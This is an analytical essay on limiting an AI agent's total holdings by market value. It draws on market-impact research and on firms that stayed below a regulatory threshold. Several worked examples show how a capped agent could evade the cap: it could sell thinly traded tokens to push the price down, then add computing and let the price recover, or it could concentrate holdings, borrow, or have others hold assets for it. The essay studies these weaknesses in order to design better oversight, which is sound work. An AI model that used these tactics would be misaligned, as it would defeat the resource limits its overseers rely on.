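# Capping an AI agent's total resources by market value when the agent can move the prices

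## What is a joint resource cap, and why state it in market value?

A resource cap limits the money, computing power, data, energy and paid services that an AI agent may hold or use. An AI agent is software that receives a goal and then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it, sometimes over days and sometimes with the ability to pay for things. Developers already limit agents, mostly to keep bills down. A more ambitious proposal would set one limit on the total market value of everything an agent holds, so that its resources stay small whatever its goal. But market prices respond to what traders buy, sell and announce, and the agent may be one of those traders.

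The main attraction of a resource cap is that we can limit an agent's resources without knowing its goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) base a scheme of legal liability on what they call the "resource constraint thesis". An agent that runs a vending machine and an agent that searches for new drugs both need money, energy and, above all, computing power, without which neither can run. Whoever controls those resources therefore has leverage over the agent, whatever its goals. In their scheme, courts use this leverage after the fact by confiscating assets, whereas a cap limits the agent's resources in advance.

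*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formal version of the point. Let Π₁ be the set of policies (complete plans of action) open to an agent with few resources and Π₂ the set open to the same agent with more, so that Π₂ contains everything in Π₁. Let V(π) be the expected value of policy π by the agent's own standard. Then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁,

where "sup" means the best value that the agent can reach or approach. Read in the other direction, taking options away never improves the agent's best result, whatever V is. The inequality assumes that the environment stays fixed and that the old options keep their value at no extra cost. It also allows equality. An agent with the job of proofreading one letter loses nothing under a cap of $10 million, so a cap is a ceiling for every goal and a real constraint only for some.

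In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for nearly any final goal, which some philosophers doubt. But he also proves that no such general notion of power ranks every pair of options an agent might face. Some pairs can be ranked only once we know what the agent wants. A cap stated as a single number does rank every pair of holdings. For example, it counts $6 million of computing as more than $5 million of cash. Given Tarsney's result, that number cannot measure power for all goals. It has to measure something more modest, and market value is a candidate because it approximates what the agent could exchange its holdings for.

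### One limit for all resources

Suppose an operator limits an agent to 10,000 hours of processor time but does not limit its money. Processor time rents for $2 an hour and the agent has $1 million. It pays another firm to run a calculation and send back the answer. The agent gets the result of 500,000 hours of computing without using any of its 10,000 hours. It needs no unusual abilities to do this. *The Agent Economy* (2026) sets out a payment design in which agents hold money, cover their own running costs and hire specialised sub-agents.

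Setting a separate limit on each resource either lets the agent's total grow too large or blocks holdings that would keep the total within bounds. Suppose there are three resources and the operator wants the agent's total to stay within $10 million. If each resource has a limit of $10 million, the agent can hold $30 million. If the operator instead splits the $10 million equally among the three limits, an agent that needs $5 million of computing and little else cannot have it.

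A limit on the total avoids the choice. Write the agent's holdings as a list of amounts h = (h₁, …, hₙ), give each resource a weight w₁, …, wₙ, and require

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ ≤ B.

This is a joint cap with limit B. If the weights are prices, the sum is an amount of money and the cap is value-denominated. The sum should count assets without subtracting debts, since an agent that has borrowed $50 million to buy computing still has $50 million of computing.

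Suppose an agent's total resources are capped at $10 million in market value. It holds $4 million in cash, 3 million computing credits (prepaid claims on a cloud provider's machines) that trade at $1 each, and 1 million units of a digital token with a quoted price of $3, which is the price at which someone can trade a very small amount now. These holdings total $10 million, exactly the limit. The token's market is thin, meaning that so little is traded that modest orders move the price a long way.

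Using market prices as the weights prevents an agent from getting under the cap by swapping one resource for another at quoted prices. Suppose an official had given computing credits a weight of $0.50 while they traded at $1. Under a cap of $10 million, an agent could move everything into credits and hold 20 million of them, worth $20 million. In general, an agent that puts everything into resource i can hold a market value of B × pᵢ/wᵢ, where pᵢ is the price, and it will look for the resource with the highest ratio of price to weight. That ratio is the same for every resource only when the weights are proportional to prices. A trade at quoted prices gives up as much value as it brings in, so the change in holdings Δh satisfies p·Δh = 0. With w = p, no such trade changes the total counted against the cap.

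Using market prices also means the operator doesn't have to decide how many tokens equal an hour of processor time. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that an agent's budget may be in money, time, computing or risk, and calls for a language in which designers can combine these different constraints. Money already serves this purpose for anything with a market price, but the probability of an unrecoverable error, Foster's example of a risk budget, has none.

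### Holdings and spending

A holdings cap limits what the agent owns at a given time, while a spending cap limits the money it pays out over a period. Each can allow what the other would prevent. Under a holdings cap of $10 million, an agent that earns and spends $1 million a day can spend $365 million a year without breaching the cap. Under a spending cap of $10 million a year, an agent can keep its revenue, accept gifts and hold assets that rise in price until it owns $500 million.

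A spending cap is much easier to run than a holdings cap because each payment is already a dollar amount. A holdings cap requires valuing things that nobody is selling at the time of the check.

The limits in current agent software are nearly all spending caps. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives the most developed formal account of them. Each contract gives the agent a list of budgets, such as 100,000 text tokens (the word fragments that language models process and providers bill for, unrelated to the traded token above), 50 calls to outside software, ten rounds of iteration and $5.00 of external cost. The agent's consumption of each resource i up to time t must stay within that resource's budget, cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ. Dollars are one entry in the list, and no exchange rate links them to the others. To summarize how near an agent is to its limits, the framework takes the largest of the fractions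 cᵢ/bᵢ and the fraction of time used, whereas a joint cap would take a weighted sum. The fractions also never fall, because consumption is cumulative, while holdings can go up and down.

On 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan's agents used 90% fewer text tokens under such a contract than without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems with a contract and 60.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 text tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it, because the framework can measure a model call's token use only after the call ends. None of the experiments let an agent trade one resource for another, so they don't test the case for a joint cap.

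OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026), a guide for developers, comes closer to the formula. In its example, which uses invented prices, a customer-support ticket has a budget of $0.02. Before each request to the model, the program sets aside the most the request could cost. For 1,200 input tokens at $8 per million and 250 output tokens at $20 per million, that is $0.0146. The first reply costs $0.01, which leaves $0.01. This is less than the $0.0146 the program would have to set aside for a second request, so it stops before sending one.

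That is a weighted sum under a single limit, w·c ≤ B, where c measures the amounts consumed rather than the amounts held. The weights come from a rate card that the developer fills in beforehand, and an agent answering support tickets cannot change OpenAI's list prices. The arrangement works because the budget covers so little, excluding charges for hosted tools and storage as well as everything the agent might own.

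Other systems limit each resource separately. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for language-model agents, a budget tracks text tokens, tool calls and dollars separately, and a run stops when any limited amount reaches zero. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, keeps rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals for each asset, so an agent near its limit in one asset may still have its whole allowance in another. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, sorts the available policies by how much they can express. The simplest specify which functions an agent may call, others limit single transactions, and the most expressive depend on history and include rate limits and bounds on cumulative spending. The survey does not include a bound on total holdings. The closest policy may be the "asset restrictions" that *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026)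 recommends for agents' wallets, but these concern the kind of asset and set no total.

The pattern exists because people wrote these limits to stop waste. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 agent frameworks in which agents overran their budgets. A single retry loop can run up thousands of dollars before an operator notices. Ye and Tan open with a $47,000 bill from two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. A spending cap protects the owner's account from this kind of waste, but an agent that makes money and keeps it would never trip one, and a holdings cap is meant to limit that kind of agent.

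### What the weights have to do

A holdings cap in market value makes three demands on its weights.

The weights have to cover every resource. A resource with no weight has no limit, so an agent constrained by the cap has reason to move its wealth there. Arbel and colleagues count rights as resources, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery, permission to use a trademark or an easement on land. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes information and human cooperation. Few of these have a market price. The cap also has to count resources that others hold for the agent. Microsoft found a small version of this problem in its cost-control system TokenOps, where two agents shared a run with a cap of $2 but each kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft's engineers fixed the fault with one shared ledger, which is feasible when both agents run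 on a test bench but much less so when an agent can pay strangers to hold things for it.

The weights also have to follow real exchange rates, for the reason given by the ratio pᵢ/wᵢ. Quoted prices track those rates well for small amounts but can be far off for large ones because of market impact, the price change that a trader's own buying or selling causes.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the weights. This is hard to reconcile with the previous requirement. If an operator fixes the weights in January, the agent can't change them, but they may be wrong by June. Live prices stay accurate, but the agent may be able to move them by trading.

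"Cannot change" has a stricter and a looser reading. Let w(a) be the weights that result if the agent follows course of action a. Under strong independence, w(a) = w(a′) for any two courses of action open to the agent, so nothing it does changes the prices used in its cap. Under weak independence, the agent can change them, but doing so costs it more than it gains. OpenAI's rate card is, for practical purposes, strongly independent of the support agent. A price from a busy exchange is at best weakly independent of anyone who trades there.

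The definition of weak independence depends on the agent's goals, which the cap was supposed to make irrelevant. An outsider can try to estimate the cost of moving a price. But the gain is room under the cap, and the value of that room depends on what the agent wants to do with it.

The $10 million agent can gain far more room under the cap than it loses by pushing the price down. Suppose it sells 20,000 of its tokens into the thin market at an average of $2, and the quoted price falls from $3 to $1. It loses $20,000 compared with selling at the old quote. It now has $4.04 million in cash, $3 million in credits, and 980,000 tokens that count for $0.98 million, for a measured total of $8.02 million. It may use its revenue to take in another $1.98 million of computing credits while keeping 98% of its tokens. If the token then returns to $3, the agent holds $11.96 million. Weak independence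 fails here for any agent that values the extra room at more than $20,000.

The capped agent benefits from a low price, whereas most of the manipulators that financial rules are designed to stop want a high one. In the familiar scheme, a promoter talks up a stock, sells to latecomers at the top and leaves them with the loss. The promoter has to find buyers before the price falls, but the agent needs very few because it means to keep nearly everything. Like the heir to a taxed estate, it wants its holdings valued low, so buying works against it by raising the measured value of what it already holds. Safeguards designed for the promoter can therefore help the agent. For example, an accounting rule that keeps an asset recorded at its purchase cost after the price has risen protects investors from inflated figures, but it would also give this agent the low valuation it wants.

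## How far do an agent's trades move prices, and what is a large holding then worth?

The quoted price of an asset applies to the first few units sold and overstates what the rest would bring. On an exchange, buyers post orders, each with a price and a quantity, and a large seller fills the highest-priced orders first, then lower ones. Scandolo and Acerbi (2011), in *Liquidity and coherent risk measures*, show this with a list of orders for shares in Poltrone Frau, an Italian furniture maker. Buyers wanted 3,300 shares at €0.925, another 1,000 at €0.92 and 5,000 more at €0.90. At the best price, 5,000 shares are worth €4,625. Selling them all at once would bring in €4,602.50, because 1,000 of them would sell at €0.92 and 700 at €0.90.

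The loss is only half a percent, but the holding is tiny. Scandolo and Acerbi also give figures for a portfolio of 36 American stocks, priced against the orders posted on a single day. Selling $1 million of it immediately would have cost 0.2% of its value. In the same proportions, selling $100 million would have cost 11.23%, mostly because of the four least traded stocks, and selling $1 billion would have cost 14.78%.

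Few large holders sell everything at once. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the most liquid Tokyo stocks, the orders waiting at the best price typically add up to about one ten-thousandth of a day's trading. A large seller therefore splits the order and waits between pieces for new buyers to arrive. This is cheaper than selling at once, but on average the price still falls as the pieces are sold.

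### Linear and square-root impact

The economist Albert Kyle published the classic model of market impact in 1985. One trader knows what an asset is really worth, others buy and sell at random, and a dealer who sets the price sees only the sum of their orders. A large net purchase may come from the informed trader, so the dealer raises the price in proportion to it:

Δp = λ × (net quantity bought), with λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ).

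Here σᵥ measures the dealer's uncertainty about the true value and σᵤ measures the amount of random trading. More random trading hides the informed trader better, so the dealer changes the price less in response to any one order. In this model, doubling an order doubles its effect on the price. The effect also lasts, because it reflects real information.

Measurements of large orders mostly show a different shape. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, summarize them in the square-root law:

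I(Q) = Yσ√(Q/V).

I(Q) is the average change in price between the start of an order and its last unit, as a fraction of the starting price. Q is the number of units in the order, and V is the number traded in the market on a normal day. The daily volatility σ is the typical size of a day's price change, also as a fraction. Y is a constant close to 1. The formula also applies to buying, where the price rises instead of falling.

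If a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and Y = 1, an order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 0.2%. An order for a full day's volume, a hundred times larger, moves it by 2%, only ten times as much. The first units sold therefore account for a disproportionate share of the price change. The formula does not include the time taken to complete the order.

That holds only for an orderly sale. Caccioli and colleagues put the limit at about 20% of the market's trading volume during the sale, so selling ten days' volume would take about 50 trading days. A faster seller can run out of buyers, and the price may then fall much further than the formula predicts. They also restrict the formula to price impacts below roughly 20%. The formula describes an average, and ordinary price movements often completely hide the effect of a single order.

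The $10 million agent's sale of 20,000 tokens, which took the quoted price from $3 to $1, is far outside these limits. Such a large drop implies a market with almost no buyers, or a seller who doesn't mind moving the price. To see what an orderly seller would do, suppose instead that 62,500 tokens trade on a normal day and the price has a daily volatility of 5%. The agent's 1 million tokens then equal sixteen days' volume.

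The best evidence for the square-root law comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024). Sato and Kanazawa had a record of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with identifiers that let them follow individual traders. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on data from a few hedge funds, which may not be typical. When one trader sent several orders in a row in the same direction, Sato and Kanazawa treated them as pieces of a single large order and measured how far the price moved over the whole order.

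They then fitted the relation I ∝ Q^δ to every stock with more than 100,000 such orders, treating the periods before and after a 2015 change to the exchange's trading system separately. The 2,299 resulting estimates of the exponent δ had a mean of 0.489. To test whether this differed from one half, they simulated prices that obeyed an exact square-root law and fitted them the same way. The simulation also gave 0.489, so the small shortfall comes from the method, and the corrected estimate is 0.500 with a standard error of 0.002. The estimates varied between stocks barely more than in the simulation. A separate fit for 1,293 active traders gave a mean exponent of 0.493. The multiplier in front of the square root, which corresponds to Y, averaged 0.84 across stocks.

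This is unusually precise for a social science, but it covers only heavily traded stocks. Some research also finds a different shape. Allaj (2018), in *Risk measuring under liquidity risk*, cites work by Blais and colleagues that found linear impact in New York Stock Exchange data.

A bigger problem for a resource cap is that the agent's order would be far larger than those studied. In the Tokyo data that Maitrier and colleagues examined, most large orders were between 0.1% and 1% of a day's volume, and even 10% was rare. Nobody sold sixteen days' volume as one order, so applying the law to the agent's tokens is an extrapolation. The law gives a fall of 5% × √16 = 20%, which could be too low or too high. Caccioli and colleagues warn that if a sale goes on for long enough, the market eventually "forgets" earlier trades and the effects of the pieces simply add up. If each day's volume lowered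 the price by 5% and none of the fall ever reversed, the price would end 56% lower. On the other hand, Maitrier and colleagues found that impact levels off for the largest orders they could observe, perhaps because other traders notice the seller and come in to buy.

### How much of the impact lasts

Researchers disagree about whether an order moves the price permanently and, if so, by how much. Caccioli and colleagues call the question controversial but don't need to settle it, because their valuation depends only on prices during the sale. A cap's operator does need an answer, because they will check the agent's holdings after it has traded.

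Van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina (2024), in *Ponzi Funds*, found that about half of a day's price impact disappears within five to ten days. They measured this on American exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds whose shares trade like stocks. They note that earlier work on single stocks found much the same using quite different data.

Researchers disagree about why trades move prices. In Kyle's model, a purchase raises the price because the buyer may have private information. Maitrier and colleagues argue that the effect is mostly mechanical. They randomly shuffled the traders' identities in the Tokyo orders, so that each reconstructed "large order" mixed trades by people with no common plan, and the square-root curve stayed the same. They also found that the effect of each small order fades roughly with the square root of the time since it went through.

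Their account has a gap, which they acknowledge and leave for later work. If impact fades that quickly, prices should rebound predictably after trades, but real prices do so very little. Even so, the shuffling experiment is hard to explain if the market responds mainly to what a particular trader knows. It suggests that an agent without special knowledge would move prices as much as anyone else, and that many small agents buying the same thing at the same time would move the price much as one large buyer would.

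How much room a sale frees under the agent's cap depends heavily on whether the price impact lasts. Suppose the agent needs cash and sells 62,500 tokens, equal to one day's volume, over a week. The price falls 5%, from $3 to $2.85, and the agent gets $2.90 on average, or $181,250. That is $6,250 less than it would have received at $3. Its remaining 937,500 tokens now count at $2.85 each, so the total measured against the cap falls by about $147,000, including the $6,250. If half the price drop reverses, the reduction shrinks to about $77,000. If all of it reverses, only the $6,250 reduction remains.

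Buying has the opposite effect. If the agent starts exactly at its limit of $10 million and buys 62,500 tokens, it pays $3.10 on average and pushes the quoted price up to $3.15. The new tokens count for about $3,000 more than the agent paid for them, and the million tokens it already had gain $150,000. Its measured total is now about $153,000 over the cap, although it only exchanged one permitted asset for another.

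The main attraction of using prices as weights is that trading at quoted prices doesn't change the agent's total, but this holds only for trades too small to move the price. With larger trades, selling an asset the agent already holds creates room under the cap and buying more of it uses up room, even if the agent doesn't intend to manipulate the price.

### Funds that raise the value of their own holdings

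When money flows into an investment fund, its manager usually buys more of what the fund already owns. If the fund holds a lot of a thinly traded stock, those purchases raise the stock's price and therefore the value of the shares the fund already held. Van der Beck and colleagues call this gain a "self-inflated" return.

One anonymous fund's holdings were twenty times the daily trading in the same stocks, so an inflow of 1% meant buying 20% of a day's volume. The fund took in more than 200% of its assets in new money, its price quadrupled between March and August 2021, and then it collapsed. A price path calculated from the fund's purchases, without price data, closely follows its actual return.

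A result from one fund could be a coincidence. Good news about a fund's stocks could also both attract money to the fund and raise the stocks' prices. To separate the effect of news from price pressure, van der Beck and colleagues used the daily holdings of 1,868 American funds from 2019 to 2024 to test whether inflows go with larger price rises where the fund's position is large relative to the stock's trading. News about the fund's theme should also lift its easily traded stocks, whereas price pressure should show up mainly in the illiquid ones. They found larger rises in the illiquid stocks, as expected from price pressure. The fitted multiplier, which corresponds to Y, was about 0.33 for single stocks and 0.78 for whole funds. A square root also fitted the daily data better than a straight line.

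For funds that are both large and concentrated, self-inflated returns explain about 8% of the variation in returns over time. Investors do not seem to notice the self-inflation. They put new money into a fund as readily after a self-inflated gain as after any other, and their money then pushes the price up again. Van der Beck and colleagues estimate that this shifts about $500 million a day between investors, mostly from those who invest late to those who invested early.

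Unlike a capped agent, a fund manager benefits from the inflated figure because it attracts customers. But in both cases the holder's recent purchases affect the measured value of the holding, and someone who sees only the total cannot tell by how much.

Much the same would apply to an AI company or agent that bought memory chips or computing capacity in bulk. New chip factories take years to build, so a large order draws on capacity that other customers also want. The order would raise the price of the chips the buyer already owned, leaving it less room under its cap. We cannot use the square-root law to estimate the increase, because the law comes from exchanges where thousands of people trade every day, while much of this hardware sells under private contracts.

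Entire markets may respond to money in this way too. In 2021 Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated that each dollar moved into the American stock market raises its total value by about $5. They attribute this to large investors being inflexible. A pension fund that must keep 60% of its money in stocks, for example, won't sell much when prices rise, so prices have to rise a long way before anyone sells to the new buyer. On the traditional view, well-informed investors would sell as soon as prices rose above what the companies were worth, so the extra dollar would barely change the market's value.

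The estimate requires finding flows of money unrelated to economic news, which is difficult for a whole market. Other explanations can also produce a similar number, including one by Bouchaud that van der Beck and colleagues mention. A typical stock has a daily volatility of about 2%, and about 0.5% of its shares trade each day. If a purchase raises the price by the daily volatility times the number of days' volume bought, then buying 1% of the company takes two days' volume and raises the price by 4%. This gives a multiplier of 4 without any assumption about pension funds.

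It is also hard to reconcile a lasting multiplier of 5 with impact that halves in two weeks, but both results may be right because the first concerns the whole stock market and the second concerns individual stocks. An investor who finds one stock too expensive can buy a similar one, but there are fewer substitutes for the whole market. If Gabaix and Koijen are even roughly right, a large inflow from one source would raise the measured value of every stock-owning agent's holdings, including those of agents that had not traded.

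### What a large holding would bring

If the quoted price overstates what a large holding would bring, one remedy is to count the holding at its liquidation value. Caccioli and colleagues propose this for banks and investment funds, and they derive it directly from the square-root law. Let p₀ be the quoted price before the sale. After the owner has sold q units, the price has fallen on average to p₀(1 − Yσ√(q/V)). Adding up what every unit brings, from the first to the last, gives

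∫₀^Q p₀(1 − Yσ√(q/V)) dq = p₀Q − ⅔ p₀YσQ√(Q/V) = p₀Q(1 − ⅔I(Q)).

The average discount is two-thirds of the discount on the last unit if impact follows a square root. With linear impact, as in Kyle's model, it would be one half. The square root gives a larger fraction because the price drops quickly at the start, so more of the units sell at a low price.

Selling ten days' volume of a stock with 2% daily volatility would push the price down by 2% × √10 = 6.3% by the last share. The average discount would be 4.2%, so a holding quoted at $3 million would sell for about $2.87 million. The agent's tokens have 5% daily volatility, and it holds sixteen days' volume. Selling them all would push the price down by 20% by the last token, with an average discount of 13.3%, so the tokens count for $2.6 million instead of $3 million. The second case is at the edge of the range in which Caccioli and colleagues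 trust the formula.

They also give a formula for markets where dealers quote prices but nobody publishes the volume. It is I = YbS√N, where S is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, N is the number of pieces in which the owner has to sell, and b is between about 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows what Caccioli and colleagues get from each formula with Y = 1. The holding is one day's volume for the futures and ten days' volume for the stocks.

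| Holding | Fall by the last unit, from volatility and volume | Fall by the last unit, from the price gap |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 futures | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Apple | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Krispy Kreme Doughnuts | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Club Med | 13.5% | 8.2% |

For Apple, the two estimates differ by a factor of three. Caccioli and colleagues think the first is more reliable, and they call all these figures rough orders of magnitude. Such rough figures may be good enough to warn a risk manager, but they are a weaker basis for a legal or contractual limit, where an agent close to its cap could choose the formula that suits it.

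The inputs can also change suddenly. In a crisis, volatility jumps and trading volume drops sharply, so the formula would mark holdings down just when falling values might set off more selling. Caccioli and colleagues therefore recommend averaging σ and V over a long period, perhaps six months, and leaving out the most recent week. If the operator of a capped agent used only the last few days' figures, a doubling of volatility would double the discount on the agent's holdings and give it more room under the cap, even though its holdings hadn't changed.

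### A total that no longer adds up

With quoted prices as weights, a joint cap limits a simple sum. Two holdings of 500,000 tokens count the same as one holding of a million, even if they are in different accounts. But Scandolo and Acerbi prove that, for holdings of the same assets, the liquidation value of a combined holding is at most the sum of the values of its parts, and with market impact it is normally less.

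Suppose the agent's tokens sit in sixteen accounts, each holding one day's trading volume, and the operator values each account separately. The last token from any one account would sell 5% below the quoted price, so the average discount is 3.3%. Each account then counts for $181,250, and all sixteen count for $2.9 million. If the operator values the same tokens as one holding, they count for $2.6 million. The $300,000 difference comes only from how the operator groups the accounts.

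The merged figure better estimates what the agent could raise by selling everything, since all sixteen accounts would be selling to the same buyers. The agent also prefers this figure because it is lower. The agent therefore gains by showing that it owns all the tokens, provided the operator would have counted them anyway, whereas most limits give people a reason to split their property among several names so that each holding looks small.

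A cap at liquidation value also rewards the agent for concentrating its wealth. Adding one token to a holding of Q tokens raises the liquidation value by only p₀(1 − I(Q)), because it makes the whole sale a little longer, and this increase shrinks as the holding grows. If the agent already holds sixteen days' volume, another token quoted at $3 uses only $2.40 of the room under the cap. An agent with $240,000 of room could therefore add either $240,000 in cash or about $300,000 worth of the token at its quoted price.

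Spreading the money across more assets has the opposite effect and raises the value of the holding. In an example from Scandolo and Acerbi, an investor divides $1 million equally among several bonds and must be ready to turn half the total into cash. The market for each bond is thin enough that selling $10,000 of it lowers its price by about 10%. With ten bonds, the portfolio is worth $807,000. With a hundred, it is worth $987,000, because the investor can raise the cash by selling a little of each. The extra $180,000 gives an ordinary investor a good reason to diversify, but it would count toward a capped agent's limit and so give the agent a reason not to.

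This matters partly because a holding that is hard to sell is often still useful. For example, if an agent owns 51% of a company with a total market value of $100 million, and 0.5% of the shares trade each day, its stake equals 102 days' volume. If the agent's sales made up a fifth of the market's trading, selling the stake would take about two years. With daily volatility of 2%, the formula gives an average discount of 13.5%. The stake would then count as $44 million instead of $51 million, even though it lets the agent choose the company's directors and control everything the company owns. If a contract barred the agent from selling the shares for five years, their liquidation value today would be zero, but the agent could still vote with them.

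Liquidation value can also understate how useful computing hardware is to an agent. A data centre built to one customer's design may be nearly impossible to resell, but it can run just as many copies of an AI system as one that would sell easily. Liquidation value measures how much cash an agent could raise, and an agent that already has what it needs has no reason to raise cash.

Debt makes the discrepancy worse. Suppose an agent has $1 million of its own, borrows $8 million and buys $9 million of an asset. If selling the whole position would lower the price by 20% by the end of the sale, the agent would receive $7.8 million, which is less than it owes. Caccioli and colleagues show that this happens whenever the ratio of assets to the owner's own money, multiplied by I(Q), is more than 1.5. Here the product is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. They want lenders and regulators to recognize this risk before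 the position grows that large. A cap that used liquidation value and subtracted debts would record this agent's resources as −$200,000 while it controlled $9 million of assets.

### The value depends on the plan to sell

Valuing a holding as if all of it had to be sold is only one option. Acerbi and Scandolo (2008), in *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk*, argue that a portfolio in an illiquid market has no single value until someone specifies the requirements its owner must be able to meet, which they call a liquidity policy. For example, a $1 billion fund might have to be able to pay out 20% in cash whenever its investors ask, while a family trust might never have to sell anything.

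Their rule finds the best way of meeting the policy. Write h for the non-cash holdings and r for the part that the owner would sell. Let L(r) be what that part would bring after market impact, and U(h − r) the value of the rest at quoted prices. Then

value = cash + the largest possible L(r) + U(h − r),

where r may be any sale that leaves the owner in line with the policy. If the policy demands nothing, the owner sells nothing and the formula gives the value at quoted prices. If it demands that everything be in cash, the formula gives the liquidation value.

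The million tokens are worth $3 million to an owner who need not sell any of them. An owner who must be ready to sell a quarter of them faces an average discount of 6.7% on that quarter, so the whole holding is worth $2.95 million. If the owner must be ready to sell them all, the holding is worth $2.6 million. *Local risk-minimization with multiple assets under illiquidity with applications in energy markets* (Christodoulou, Detering and Meyer-Brandis, 2018) makes the same observation about energy contracts, that once the price depends on the size of the trade, the realizable value depends on how the owner sells.

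A bank's policy follows from its obligations to depositors and lenders, but it is less clear where an agent's should come from. If the operator asks what the agent intends to sell, the agent can say it will sell everything, get a lower valuation, and then keep it all. The operator could avoid this by imposing one policy on every agent, but the choice of policy would be arbitrary and could change the total by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

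Accountants and tax authorities differ on whether to discount a large holding for its size. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 13 and its American counterpart, ASC 820, a company that holds a stock with a quoted price in an active market must report the price times the number of shares, with no discount for size, even if the holding is many times the normal daily volume. The reasoning is that the discount would come from the company's decision to sell in one large block, not from a feature of the shares.

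American estate tax allows a reduction, called a blockage discount, in the taxable value of a very large block of stock. If the executor can show that the market could not absorb the block in a reasonable time without a fall in the price, the tax can be based on what the block would bring in another kind of sale, such as one to an underwriter who buys it all and resells it. The executor has to supply the evidence, and has an incentive to do so because a lower value means less tax.

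The accounting rule suits a cap better. It doesn't depend on the agent's plans or give a discount for concentration, and when it is wrong about the cash a holding would bring, it usually overstates it, which makes the cap stricter. The agent can still change the quoted price by trading. A blockage discount doesn't prevent this, since it normally starts from the same quoted price, and it gives the agent another way to change its own weights. Even if an operator fixed p₀, σ and V a year in advance, the weight on each token would be p₀(1 − ⅔I(Q)), which falls as the agent buys more tokens. A cap at liquidation value therefore fails strong independence however the operator chooses the prices.

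## Do people and learning systems move the values a rule measures them by?

A cap measured in market value could fail strong independence and still work if agents rarely found it worthwhile to move the prices. Such caps are still a proposal, so there is no record of how AI agents behave under one. Evidence about companies is a partial substitute. Some legal duties begin only when a company's market value reaches a set figure, and economists have studied what companies do just below that figure. Researchers have also trained programs to trade in simulated markets where the programs gain from moving a price.

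### Companies just below $75 million

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess the internal controls that keep its accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to report on them. According to an industry association, complying cost small companies up to 3% of their revenue, compared with about 0.5% for the average multibillion-dollar company. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, kept postponing the requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's report.

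Public float is the market value of the shares owned by outsiders, excluding directors, managers and large shareholders. Each company measures it once a year, on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. Like the total under a joint cap, the float is a quantity multiplied by a market price, and a company near the threshold may want it to be low. Suppose outsiders own 12.8 million shares at $6 each, for a float of $76.8 million. A price of $5.85 on the measurement day would reduce the float to $74.88 million. With the price still at $6, the float would fall to the same level if directors bought 320,000 of the shares, or if the company decided that someone who owns that many counts as an insider.

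Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared 806 exempt companies with 485 fairly small companies that had to comply. The second group had little reason to hold its float down, because until December 2005 a company whose float had once reached $75 million could escape the duty only by keeping both its float and its revenue below $25 million for two years. Gao and colleagues then measured how the gap between the groups changed from 1999–2001, before the Act, to 2003–2005. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as the state of the economy.

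Compared with the others, the exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and had fewer shares in outsiders' hands. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter when they measured their float. The evidence was weaker for companies further below the threshold, which had less reason to worry about crossing it.

Some of these companies really did stay smaller. An agent that gives money away to stay under its cap is also doing what the cap's designer intended. But a company that publishes bad news in the quarter when its value is measured lowers that measurement while still owning everything it did before.

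If companies were pushing the price down only for the measurement, it should recover afterwards. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You, 2012) found that companies near the threshold temporarily lost market value in the measurement quarters, while the comparison companies gained. Managers seem to have held down reported earnings to lower investors' expectations, and there was some evidence of insider trading to reduce the float. The temporary loss was more likely where the chief executive was powerful and weakly monitored. Gao and colleagues objected to an early version of the study because its near-threshold group mixed exempt companies with companies that already had to comply, which makes the results hard to interpret.

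A company can also lower its float without affecting the share price, by classifying more of its shares as belonging to insiders. Gao returned to the subject in 2016 with a study of 716 companies, each with a total market value between $75 million and $150 million. According to *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023), Gao estimated each company's float from ownership records and compared the estimate with the reported figure. Companies that could expect higher compliance costs classified more of their shares as insider-owned. An agent's operator would face the same classification problem when deciding whether tokens in a partner's account belong to the agent.

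Companies also grew in ways that the float doesn't measure. New shares sold to outsiders add to the float but borrowed money does not, so exempt companies could borrow to pay for new projects and still stay below $75 million. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*, by David Weber and Yanhua Sunny Yang on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that among exempt companies that raised outside money, the likelihood of issuing shares rather than debt fell by 19.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. That is a large drop, since in the whole sample 47% issued shares.

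### How much bunching, and what it means

The studies so far show companies taking steps to stay small, but not how many stayed below the threshold as a result. To find out, Dharmapala sorted the floats that companies reported for 1993 to 2015 into bands $1 million wide. He fitted a smooth curve to the number of companies in each band between $50 million and $150 million, leaving out the bands near the threshold, and used it to estimate how many companies would have been in those bands without the rule. An excess over this estimate just below the threshold is called bunching.

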